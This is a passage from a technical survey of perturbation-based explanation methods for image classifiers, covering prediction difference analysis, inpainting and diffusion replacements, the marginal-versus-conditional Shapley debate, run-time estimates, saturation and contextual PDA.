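The improvements are small, about seven photographs in 2,000 for MP2. A box around the entire photograph, which requires no explanation method, has an error of just under 40 per cent, so the sliding patch is hardly better even with the inpainter.

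The sliding patch improved because grey squares affect the output even when they are far from the object. When a patch of 53 by 53 pixels lay outside the object's box, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average if the patch was grey and by 0.04 if the inpainter filled it. Grey patches therefore tend to produce a wide blob around the object.

Agarwal and Nguyen also tested robustness by varying settings that ideally wouldn't affect the explanation. They used five patch sizes for the sliding patch, five random batches of hidden segments for LIME and three mask resolutions for MP2, and measured how similar the resulting maps were. The inpainter made the maps more similar on all three similarity measures for LIME and MP2, and on two of the three for the sliding patch. For LIME, the inpainter's advantage was about three times as large with 150 segments as with 50.

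They attribute LIME's instability to the images with greyed-out segments, to which the classifier often assigns a probability near zero whichever segments are hidden. The linear model then has little variation to fit, so the map changes with each new batch of images. For many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects, though, LIME was more consistent with grey than with the inpainter.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) had already used the same inpainter in its method, FIDO. According to *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021), FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being dropped. It draws a random mask from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels, runs the network and adjusts the probabilities based on the result. The final probabilities form the heat map.

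In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted parts of the surrounding net that a rival method left out. Chang and colleagues suggest that the network uses this context. If they are right, the highlighted net is informative, even though it would count against the map in a comparison with the fish's bounding box.

In the comparison by Agarwal and Nguyen, FIDO had a localisation error of 27.9 per cent, higher than that of MP2 with or without the inpainter. They attribute this to FIDO's search for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label, which requires the inpainter to fill in the whole background around an object. In their trial with 50 bird photographs, DeepFill-v1 pasted feathers and beaks into the background when given this task, but it gave realistic results when it removed the bird and extended the scenery. How well an inpainter works therefore depends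 on which part of the picture is missing.

Filling one image of 512 by 512 pixels took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on ordinary processors. The sliding patch visits 4,356 positions, so at the faster speed the inpainting alone would take about 15 minutes per photograph. LIME with 1,000 samples would take a little over three minutes. These figures assume one filling per hole. Prediction difference analysis averages over many possible contents, and Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff consider methods that use a single filling potentially unreliable. With ten fillings per position, inpainting for the sliding patch would take almost two and a half hours.

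### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Different noise gives different images, so the model can fill a removed region in as many ways as the average requires. Each filling takes many runs of the diffusion model, in addition to the forward pass through the network being explained.

Ademi and colleagues compared several replacements on portraits of 64 by 64 pixels. One uses a diffusion model to fill hidden segments. Two others alter the entire face, one with the same diffusion model and the other with a normalising flow, an invertible network that converts an image into a point in a simple distribution and back. The program measures how much each segment has changed and fits LIME's linear model to these amounts. The researchers measured how far the altered portraits were from the training portraits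 in a trained network's internal representation to find out which were out-of-distribution.

| Images | Distance from training portraits |
|---|---|
| Flow, whole face altered | 398 |
| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion, whole face altered | 415 |
| Diffusion, hidden segments filled | 418 |
| Segments replaced by their mean colour | 423 |
| Segments blurred | 496 |
| Segments grey | 611 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
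| Segments black | 717 |

By this measure, a picture of a lorry is more like a portrait than a portrait with black segments is. Filling the segments with the mean colour did almost as well as using the diffusion model, probably because it barely changes such a small picture. That also means it removes little information.

Making 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds with the simple replacements, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model that alters the whole face. A photograph of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, has twelve times as many pixels as these portraits, so sampling would take considerably longer. The generative model also has to be trained on the classifier's training data or similar data, which a user who can only submit inputs to the classifier may not have.

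Larger diffusion models also have failures. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to replace pixels in a test of heat maps. The model replaced isolated pixels poorly, so the test replaces 16 by 16 patches instead. When more than half of the picture was missing, the model often just added another object. Methods that remove features in large combinations have to fill many gaps of this size.

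Altering the whole face can also make the map highlight features the classifier doesn't use. Ademi and colleagues imagine a data set in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The sampler would then change hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both, even if the classifier uses only the hair. They consider this useful for finding accidental correlations and accept that their method explains the model and the data together.

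Jin, Zhu and Fletcher (2025), in *Feature Attribution for Deep Learning Models Through Total Variance Decomposition*, use a diffusion model for a different kind of weight. They split the variance of the network's output $f$ into a part that the feature $x_i$ explains and a part that it leaves unexplained:

$$\text{Var}(f) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(f \mid x_i)\big]$$

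The weight is the first term on the right divided by the total. With plenty of test data, a program can compute it directly. When data are scarce, the diffusion model generates inputs that share a given value of the feature and differ in everything else, the reverse of prediction difference analysis. Jin and colleagues demonstrated the method on artificial images with known correct answers and on brain scans. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and describes the network's behaviour over many inputs, so it can't show whether a feature counted for or against a class in one prediction.

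### The dispute over marginal and conditional replacement

Better generative models bring the replacements closer to the conditional distribution, but researchers disagree over whether this is the right distribution to aim for. The disagreement is sharpest for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could become known. (Papers on the subject often call conditional replacement "observational" and marginal replacement "interventional".)

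*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal replacement using the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. Suppose both are 1, and we remove the first and keep the second. Marginal replacement draws the first input without regard to the second, so the average output is 1/2, the same as when both inputs are removed. Conditional replacement draws the first input given that the second is 1, so the average output is 1, and the second input appears relevant even though the model ignores it.

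| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0 |

With conditional replacement, learning $x_2$ before $x_1$ reveals $x_1$ and raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, while learning it after $x_1$ adds nothing. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the mean of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25, so $x_2$ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it. If the two inputs agreed in only 90 per cent of cases, $x_2$ would still get 0.2.

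Prediction difference analysis avoids this mistake. It keeps $x_1$ known while it varies $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets zero weight with either distribution. But with conditional replacement, $x_1$ gets zero weight too, like the pixel that always has the same value as its neighbour.

Janzing and colleagues base their case on causality. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, a researcher should set it by hand and leave the others as they are. Setting $x_2$ by hand doesn't change $x_1$, so the replacement values should come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the inputs held fixed. The removed features can still be drawn together, which preserves the correlations among them. SHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values, originally aimed at conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing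 and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the correct quantity and that attempts to improve on the approximation were a mistake.

They also ran simulations with linear models, in which marginal replacement came closer to the correct weights. But they defined the correct weight as the coefficient times the distance of the input from its mean, which is exactly what marginal replacement computes for a linear model. Someone who prefers conditional weights would reject that definition, so the simulations don't settle which kind of replacement is better.

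The main objection to marginal replacement is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example, it needs the outputs for $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$ and for $x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1$, which never occur in the data. A deep network isn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them need not be sensible. Blücher and colleagues add that ignoring dependencies between features makes explanations easy to attack. For instance, a dishonest developer could build a model that detects impossible inputs and behaves harmlessly on them.

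A second model that returns $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ gives the same output as the first for every input that can occur. Conditional replacement gives both models the same weights, 0.25 and 0.25, while marginal replacement gives all the weight to $x_1$ in the first and to $x_2$ in the second. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor for $x_2$ breaks needs the marginal weights. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome has no reason to treat the two models differently.

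Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. They illustrate the use of marginal replacement with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was expected because the model is linear, so a feature's marginal weight is exactly the change in the log-odds from setting that feature to its mean. It's still the relevant comparison for an applicant who wants a different prediction from this particular model.

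For the opposite case, the researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, because it also gave weight to genes that the regression had dropped. But marginal weights did about as well when the researchers used an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional weights took six hours on a laptop. So even a user who wants to learn about the data may do better to change the model than the replacement distribution.

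Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional replacement gave body mass index a weight, although it wasn't an input to the model. They point out that this could help detect a model that discriminates through substitutes for an excluded feature. But telling someone that the model had used their body mass index would be a serious error.

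*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. If changing one feature would also change another, the method counts both effects and reports the direct and indirect parts separately. Such a model is hard to imagine for the pixels of a photograph. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. It also classifies several works the opposite way from Chen and colleagues, so a reader of any Shapley explanation should check which average the program computed.

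### Networks that accept missing patches

A convolutional network slides its filters over a grid of pixels, so the grid can't have holes. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Because it processes the tokens as a set, a program can leave some out and run the network on the rest. Each removal then takes one forward pass, which is faster than usual because there are fewer tokens.

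Jain and colleagues compared a vision transformer, ViT-S, with the similarly sized ResNet-50. The transformer mostly kept its original label even when large parts of the photograph were missing, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related. With parts of a photograph of a flatworm removed, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whereas ViT-S labelled it "flatworm" or "sea slug".

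They also retrained both networks with half the patches missing at random. This made ResNet-50 much more stable and changed the transformer little, so a convolutional network can be trained to handle black patches. But the retraining took around 20 hours on four graphics processors and produced a new network, whose feature weights may not apply to the original.

Dropping tokens avoids the arbitrary choice of a colour, but it requires access to the network's internals and works only for patches on the transformer's grid. It doesn't fully avoid the out-of-distribution problem, because the standard ViT-S was trained only on complete photographs. Its labels remained sensible in the experiments, but a feature weight depends on the probability, and the probability for an incomplete set of tokens is not guaranteed to equal the average over what the missing patches could have contained.

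Training a network with missing patches pushes its output towards the conditional average, because the usual training loss is lowest when the output matches how often each class occurs among photographs with the same visible patches. The dispute over the conditional average therefore applies here too. A patch that has no effect on the output for the complete photograph can still get a nonzero Shapley value, because the network has learned to use it when a similar patch is missing.

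## Why does prediction difference analysis take so long, and how much faster can it be made?

PDA is slow because the program runs the whole network again for every replacement of every patch. In a photograph of $n$ by $n$ pixels, a patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels can take $n-k+1$ horizontal positions and as many vertical ones. With $S$ replacements at each position, the number of forward passes is

$$S(n-k+1)^2$$

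Analyzing a photograph of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, with ten by ten patches and ten samples per patch takes 10 × 215², or 462,250, passes through the network, plus one for the unaltered photograph.

The number of passes grows with the area of the picture. A photograph twice as wide and twice as high needs 1.93 million passes, and a convolutional network also does about four times as much arithmetic in each, so the total work rises roughly seventeenfold. Mapping more classes doesn't require more passes, because each pass returns the probabilities of all the classes.

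### Run times

Zhou and Kainz, in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, calculated how long the analysis takes for VGG-16, the slowest of the three networks that Zintgraf and colleagues had explained. They counted one patch per pixel instead of one per possible patch position, which gives 501,760 passes, about 9 per cent too many. Their Tesla K80 graphics processor had enough memory to run 160 images at once with this network, so the analysis took 3,136 batches of about 3.3 seconds each, or 172 minutes. With the exact count, the total is 159 minutes.

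Drawing the replacement patches took about another five minutes on an ordinary Intel processor. The program factorises the covariance matrix of the Gaussian into $LL^T$, draws a list $u$ of independent standard normal numbers, and computes $\mu + Lu$. Zhou and Kainz timed this for patches of 100 numbers, but a colour patch of the same size has 300 numbers, so sampling probably takes longer in practice.

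Zintgraf and colleagues reported an average of 20 minutes per photograph for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, on a graphics processor they don't name. *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation* (Wei, Chang and colleagues, 2018) also reports about 30 minutes for GoogLeNet, on a Titan X. The brain scans took around half an hour each on an ordinary processor, even though they were classified by logistic regression, a far smaller model than any of these networks. If the blocks stayed within the twelve slices, there were about 95,000, which would require about 950,000 evaluations at ten samples per block. Zintgraf and colleagues consider such waits acceptable in medicine, where patients often wait longer for test results.

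*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) compares PDA with LIME and with the paper's own variant, contextual PDA, which enlarges each patch to full size and classifies it on its own. The table gives the average times for one explanation, measured on a 3.1 GHz Intel processor for the first row and a single Tesla K80 for the others.

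| Network | PDA (minutes) | Contextual PDA (seconds) | LIME (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no graphics processor | 380.8 | 108.6 | 5.2 |
| AlexNet | 20.7 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| VGG-16 | 86.6 | 42.7 | 5.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 184.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| ResNet | 97.2 | 49.1 | 4.5 |
| DenseNet | 61.3 | 30.4 | 3.4 |

The graphics processor made PDA 18 times faster for AlexNet but LIME only 1.3 times faster. LIME must therefore spend most of its time on work other than running the network.

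The three sources give similar run times for AlexNet of 20, 21 and 18 minutes, the last calculated from the batch time Zhou and Kainz measured. For VGG-16, the run times range from 70 to 172 minutes, and the two longest, 87 and 172, come from the same model of graphics processor. However, Gu and Tresp used PyTorch, while Zhou and Kainz used Caffe, an older library. Batch size can also change the speed. PDA's run time therefore depends on the program and the machine, but the number of forward passes does not.

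These machines are now old. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 4,992 images per second for ViT-Base, a vision transformer, on one H100 processor, and 9,366 on the newer B200. At those speeds, 462,250 passes would take 93 seconds on the H100 and 49 on the B200. These are the manufacturer's figures, for artificial data and 8-bit arithmetic. PDA depends on small differences between probabilities, which 8-bit arithmetic may blur, so a careful user would probably choose higher precision and wait longer. At its old speed, sampling would take five minutes, longer than running the network, unless the program moved it to the graphics processor.

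A minute and a half is tolerable for one photograph, but computing maps for all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take an H100 almost 54 days.

### Are ten samples enough?

The average over $S$ samples estimates the prediction without the patch. If the individual predictions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error of the estimate is $\sigma/\sqrt{S}$, so halving the error takes four times as many forward passes.

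Log-odds magnify this error when the prediction is close to certain. A small error $\Delta p$ in the average probability changes the weight by about

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p(1-p)\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

An error of 0.005 in $p$ shifts the weight by 0.03 bits at $p$ = 0.5 and by about 0.7 bits at $p$ = 0.99. Ten samples produce an error of that size if the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.016. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 250 samples per patch, or 11.6 million forward passes for the photograph.

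The errors also don't cancel completely. Suppose the true average is 0.99 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.985 or 0.995. The log-odds of these two estimates are 6.04 and 7.64 bits, which average 6.84, whereas the log-odds of the true average is 6.63. The weight is therefore 0.2 bits too low on average. Averaging over the overlapping patches reduces the random scatter but not this bias.

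Rare replacements cause larger errors. Suppose one replacement in twenty lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.20 and the rest leave it unchanged. The correct weight is 2.4 bits. There is a 60 per cent chance that the ten samples include none of the rare replacements, in which case the estimated weight is zero. If they include exactly one, the estimate is 3.3 bits.

Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they used more than ten samples. Wei and colleagues found similar maps with 10, 20, 30 and 40 samples, but they show the comparison for only one photograph and judge it by eye. Zhou and Kainz took a single patch in a randomly chosen photograph and compared the sampled probability with one calculated from an average patch. The difference fluctuated strongly when there were few samples.

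They also found signs of this noise in finished maps. In a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, PDA with ten samples gave the largest weights to a stretch of wall beside her. Their faster method, which uses the exact mean of the possible replacements, did not highlight the wall. When they replaced the exact mean with the mean of ten random samples, the wall was highlighted again. The effect was much weaker in their other four photographs, so ten samples don't always produce a false highlight.

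Ten samples are often enough to show the general appearance of a map in which each pixel's weight is an average over 100 patches, but they are too few to reliably estimate the number of bits for a single patch, especially when the network is almost certain.

### Skipping repeated arithmetic

Two altered copies of a photograph share nearly all of their pixels, so most of the arithmetic for the second copy repeats the arithmetic for the first. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) presents Krypton, a tool that avoids this repetition. Krypton runs the network once on the original photograph and stores the output of every layer. For each altered copy, it recalculates only the values that the altered patch can affect.

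In a convolutional layer, each output depends on a small window of inputs, so a change in one patch spreads only a little further with each layer. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, have to be recalculated completely, but convolutions typically account for 90 per cent or more of the total computation.

Krypton produced exactly the same maps up to five times faster, and approximate maps up to 35 times faster. Nakandala and colleagues designed it for grey patches with one filling per position, but the idea also suits PDA, since each PDA sample changes only one patch, and the exact version would leave the weights unchanged. However, Krypton needs access to the network's layers, so users who can only submit inputs and read probabilities can't use it. It would also save little in a vision transformer, where each layer can pass information from any patch to all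 the others.

The other ways of saving time reduce the number of passes. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of ten by ten, the counts are:

| Procedure | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Every position, ten samples | 462,250 |
| Every position, one average patch | 46,225 |
| Every fifth position, ten samples | 18,490 |
| 200 irregular segments, ten samples | 2,000 |
| Every fifth position, one average patch | 1,849 |

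### Larger steps between patches

If the patch moves $s$ pixels at a time instead of one (a stride of $s$), the number of positions falls by a factor of about $s^2$. With a stride of 5, PDA needs about 25 times fewer passes, which would reduce the 87 minutes that Gu and Tresp measured for VGG-16 to about three and a half minutes.

The map becomes coarser because pixels in the same 5 by 5 block get the same weight. Gu and Tresp found that large strides made contextual PDA's maps look jagged, but that the effect was negligible for strides up to 5.

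A larger stride also removes much of the averaging that reduces sampling error in PDA. With a stride of 5, most pixels lie in only four patches, so their weights are based on 40 altered photographs instead of 1,000. Zintgraf and colleagues claimed that ten samples are enough for overlapping patches one pixel apart, but ten may not be enough at this stride. A user could compensate by taking more samples. With a stride of 5 and 50 samples per patch, PDA would still be five times faster than usual.

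### Superpixels

A superpixel is an irregular segment of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Wei and colleagues divided each photograph into 200 superpixels and computed one weight for each superpixel, using ten samples per weight. This takes 2,000 forward passes per photograph.

Their program makes a superpixel unknown by filling it with a single colour. It sorts the photograph's pixels into 512 colour groups, using eight levels each of red, green and blue, and draws colours at random in proportion to how often they occur in the photograph. The map for a photograph of a vulture looked more sensible with this method than when colours were drawn uniformly from all possible colours, because the uniform draw led the map to highlight most of the surrounding sky.

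The method took about 3 minutes for GoogLeNet on a Titan X, while ordinary PDA took about 30. This tenfold gain is surprisingly small, since the number of passes fell by a factor of 231. Each pass took about 90 milliseconds, compared with 4 for ordinary PDA, probably because the program ran the photographs one at a time instead of in large batches. At 4 milliseconds per pass, the explanation would take about 8 seconds.

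Superpixels make the map less detailed. All the pixels in a superpixel get the same weight, so the map can't show that only part of the segment matters. Using more superpixels gives finer maps, but Wei and colleagues found that inconsistency and noise also increased. They recommend the method partly because its maps agree with the visible parts of the picture. But the segmentation program draws the superpixel boundaries before the network runs, so a clean outline around a starfish isn't evidence that the network relied on the starfish.

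The replacement is also cruder than in the method of Zintgraf and colleagues. It fills the segment with a flat colour regardless of the neighbouring pixels, which can disturb the network in the same way as a grey square.

Wei and colleagues also let users select regions of the image, which avoids computing the rest of the map. In a photograph that the network classified as a pirate ship, selecting the hull gave a larger weight than selecting the mast. The program replaces the colours of all the selected superpixels together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the selection. Computing the weight for a selection of two to four superpixels took between 30 seconds and 3 minutes.

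### One average patch instead of ten samples

Zhou and Kainz replace the ten samples with a single patch, the mean of the Gaussian given the surrounding pixels. Each position then needs one forward pass and no random sampling.

The justification starts with a different kind of average. Let $q(w)$ be the probability of replacement $w$, and let $p_j(w)$ and $z_j(w)$ be the probability and the score of class $j$ with that replacement in the photograph. PDA takes the ordinary, arithmetic mean of $p_c(w)$. Zhou and Kainz take a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together after raising each to the power $q(w)$. They then normalise it, dividing by the sum over all classes so that the results sum to one:

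$$\tilde{p}_c = \frac{\prod_w p_c(w)^{q(w)}}{\sum_j \prod_w p_j(w)^{q(w)}}$$

The softmax makes each $p_j(w)$ equal to $e^{z_j(w)}$ divided by a total that is the same for every class. These totals appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel, leaving

$$\tilde{p}_c = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_c}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{z}_j}}, \qquad \bar{z}_j = \sum_w q(w)\, z_j(w)$$

The normalised geometric mean of the probabilities is therefore exactly the softmax of the average scores. This saves much time only if the average is moved down through the network, layer by layer, until it applies to the pixels. Otherwise, the program still has to run the network on every replacement to get the scores.

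For a linear layer, the step is exact because the average of the outputs equals the output for the average input. Convolutional layers, fully connected layers and batch normalisation are all linear in this sense. The equality fails for ReLU layers, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If a unit's input is equally likely to be −1 or 1, its average output is 0.5, but the output for the average input is 0.

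For a normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the error is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. The error is close to zero when the mean is many standard deviations from 0, because the input then almost always has the same sign.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring numbers, breaks the equality too. Zhou and Kainz prove that the error for the largest of $k$ independent, normally distributed numbers is at most $\ln k$ plus half the largest variance. This bound is still $\ln k$ when the variance is zero, so it doesn't prove their conclusion that the error is small if the variance is small.

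To see whether real networks meet the condition for ReLU layers, they drew 160 replacements for the top left corner of one photograph and recorded the inputs to the ReLU layers after two fully connected layers. In both AlexNet and VGG-16, the mean of most inputs was large compared with the standard deviation. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a corner patch usually matters little to the prediction and they didn't examine the early convolutional layers, where the change should be greatest.

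Zhou and Kainz then tested the whole approximation on AlexNet. For 200 photographs, they compared the probability for the average patch with the mean probability over 500 samples, always at the same position. The error was very close to zero for more than half of the photographs, and larger errors were rarer. However, the error must be small wherever the patch has no effect on the prediction, and the test doesn't separate out those cases. It also measures errors in probability, and a small error in probability can be a large error in bits when the prediction is close to certain. They expect errors to build up in deeper networks such as VGG-16.

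Even without ReLU layers, the geometric mean changes the weight. With two classes, using it amounts to taking the log-odds before averaging, which Blücher and Strodthoff reject. The average patch can also be implausible. If a dark branch could run through either the left or the right of a patch, the average is a faint smear across both sides.

In return, the method ran ten times faster than ordinary PDA on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which would reduce the 172 minutes for VGG-16 to about 17. Its maps were also less noisy. In both methods' maps of a Siberian husky, the ears and nose were strong evidence for the class and the forehead was evidence against it. The chest was also evidence against it in ordinary PDA, but had almost no weight in the faster method. For a bee-eater, the feathers on the bird's back had opposite signs in the two maps. Zhou and Kainz suggest that sampling noise causes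 most of the differences in which regions stand out, and that the approximation error mainly affects how strongly those regions stand out.

### Estimating the change from a derivative

The program can avoid rerunning the network altogether if it assumes that the output changes in a straight line. If $x'$ is the photograph with the average patch in place and $f$ the class probability, then

$$f(x) - f(x') \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot (x - x')$$

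where $\nabla f(x)$ contains the derivative of the probability with respect to every pixel. One forward and one backward pass supply these derivatives for all the patches.

*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses this approximation for video, on the assumption that hiding a small region changes the input only slightly. The method counts only decreases in the output, so it would miss evidence against a class. Zhou and Kainz tried the approximation on photographs and found that it captured some important features but produced maps too noisy to interpret.

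A derivative describes only slight changes, but even a small region can change a great deal, for instance from black to white. The derivative of the probability can also underestimate the change when the network is nearly certain, because it contains the factor $1-p$. At $p$ = 0.9999 this factor is 0.0001, so the estimated change is close to zero even for a patch whose removal would halve the probability. Using the derivative of the log-odds avoids this factor but still assumes that the log-odds change linearly with the input.

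### Is contextual PDA hundreds of times faster?

Gu and Tresp state that contextual PDA runs hundreds of times faster than PDA. It needs one pass per patch instead of $S$, and they use a stride of $s = 5$. They calculate the speedup as $S \times s^2$, which is 250 for $S = 10$ samples.

The measured gains are smaller. On the graphics processor, contextual PDA was 115 (AlexNet) to 122 (VGG-16) times faster than PDA. Only the test without a graphics processor, where it was 210 times faster, supports the claim of "hundreds". If PDA used ten samples, each pass of contextual PDA took about twice as long on the graphics processor as a pass of PDA. The ratio is similar for all five networks, so a fixed time for enlarging each patch can't explain it, but smaller batches might.

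The comparison also uses a stride of 5 for contextual PDA and 1 for PDA, which accounts for a factor of 25 out of the 250. PDA can use the larger stride too. If it also uses one average patch per position, it needs 1,849 passes, the same number as contextual PDA. The choice between the two should therefore depend on what their weights mean rather than on speed.

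## How is credit divided when features overlap or act together?

Removing one feature at a time fails when another feature can take its place. Suppose a model has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the class probability $f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. For the input (1, 1, 0) the output is 1. It stays 1 if any single input becomes unknown, because at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is still known to be 1. PDA therefore gives all three features a weight of zero, although the output would be 0 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both 0.

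Štrumbelj and Kononenko raised this objection to PDA using the Boolean expression 1 OR 1. The result is still 1 when either one of the values is unknown, so masking one value at a time leads to the conclusion that neither value matters.

Gu and Tresp, who use the example with the maximum, call the problem saturation, where several features support a class and the output stays the same when some of them are removed. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because the predictions with and without those features are equal and their difference is zero on any scale.

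### Five networks and a zebra

Gu and Tresp tested for saturation using a photograph of two zebras. They made three copies, one without a zebra's head and two without parts of the body, and ran them through five networks. The table gives the probability of the class "zebra".

| Network | Original | Head removed | Part of body removed | Another part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
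| VGG-16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

Every probability changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest change was an increase. Filling the holes with noise led to the same conclusion.

The probability scale accounts for some of this stability. When the head disappeared, VGG-16's probability fell by only 0.0004, but that is roughly 2.3 bits in log-odds (the probabilities are rounded, so this is imprecise). Gu and Tresp therefore repeated the test with the raw scores. Saturation persisted in some networks, including Inception-v3 and ResNet, so the softmax can't be the only cause. One photograph is enough to show that saturation occurs in real networks, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

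Blücher and Strodthoff consider calibration the natural way to deal with saturation. Calibration spreads out probabilities clustered just below 1, which makes small differences visible. It can't help in the example with the maximum, because there is no difference to enlarge.

### Classifying a patch on its own

Gu and Tresp's own remedy, contextual PDA, keeps one feature and makes all the others unknown. The resulting drop in the class probability measures what the others contributed together:

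$$R_{\setminus i} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x_i)$$

The method divides this amount equally among the other $n-1$ features. A feature's weight is the sum of all the shares it receives:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{\setminus j}$$

In their example, Gu and Tresp count an absent feature as 0. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone then gives an output of 1, so keeping just one of them causes no drop. Keeping only $x_3$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ share that drop equally, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If absent features are treated as coin tosses instead, the output with only $x_3$ known averages 3/4, and the weights shrink to 1/8, 1/8 and 0.

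Rearranging the formula shows that $r_i$ equals $p(c \mid x_i)/(n-1)$ plus a constant that is the same for every feature. Contextual PDA therefore ranks features by the class probability each gets on its own. Gu and Tresp acknowledge this, but prefer their formula because a probability is never negative and so can't represent evidence against a class. With many patches, however, the sign depends almost entirely on the constant. For 1,849 patches, the probability term varies by at most 0.0005, so the formula will usually give every patch in a photograph the same sign.

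Judging features alone has the opposite weakness to PDA's. In Robnik-Šikonja's table with four columns, the class depends on whether the first three contain an odd number of ones. PDA handles this case correctly, but contextual PDA gives all four columns a weight of 0.5, including the irrelevant fourth, because knowing any single value leaves the probability at 0.5.

For photographs, contextual PDA classifies the enlarged patch instead of averaging over everything outside it. This makes sense only if the network can recognise a piece of an object at any position and scale. Gu and Tresp consider the method unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects, such as handwritten digits. They found that patches of about 20 by 20 pixels worked well, but very small patches are meaningless on their own.

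In a photograph of a tiger, PDA highlighted both the animal and the grass, whereas contextual PDA highlighted the tiger. Gu and Tresp suggest that saturation caused PDA to highlight the grass: removing part of the tiger hardly lowered the output, so the slight drop from removing grass was noticeable by comparison. But the network may also have used the grass as context. Contextual PDA couldn't have shown this, because the network is unlikely to classify a patch of grass on its own as a tiger.

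They also covered the strongest point of each map with a uniform patch of 9 by 9 pixels in 1,000 photographs and measured the fall in log-odds. The fall was larger for contextual PDA than for PDA or LIME. This is surprising because PDA is designed to measure the effect of removing a single patch. The cause may be sampling noise in PDA or the difference between its replacement patches and a uniform one.

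### The Shapley value

PDA asks what a feature adds when all the others are known, and contextual PDA asks what each feature achieves alone. The Shapley value averages over these cases and everything in between. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. A value function $v$ gives the amount $v(S)$ that each coalition $S$ of players can win, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. If the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to the winnings of those already there. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining:

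$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to $v(N)$.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
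- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a game is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two.

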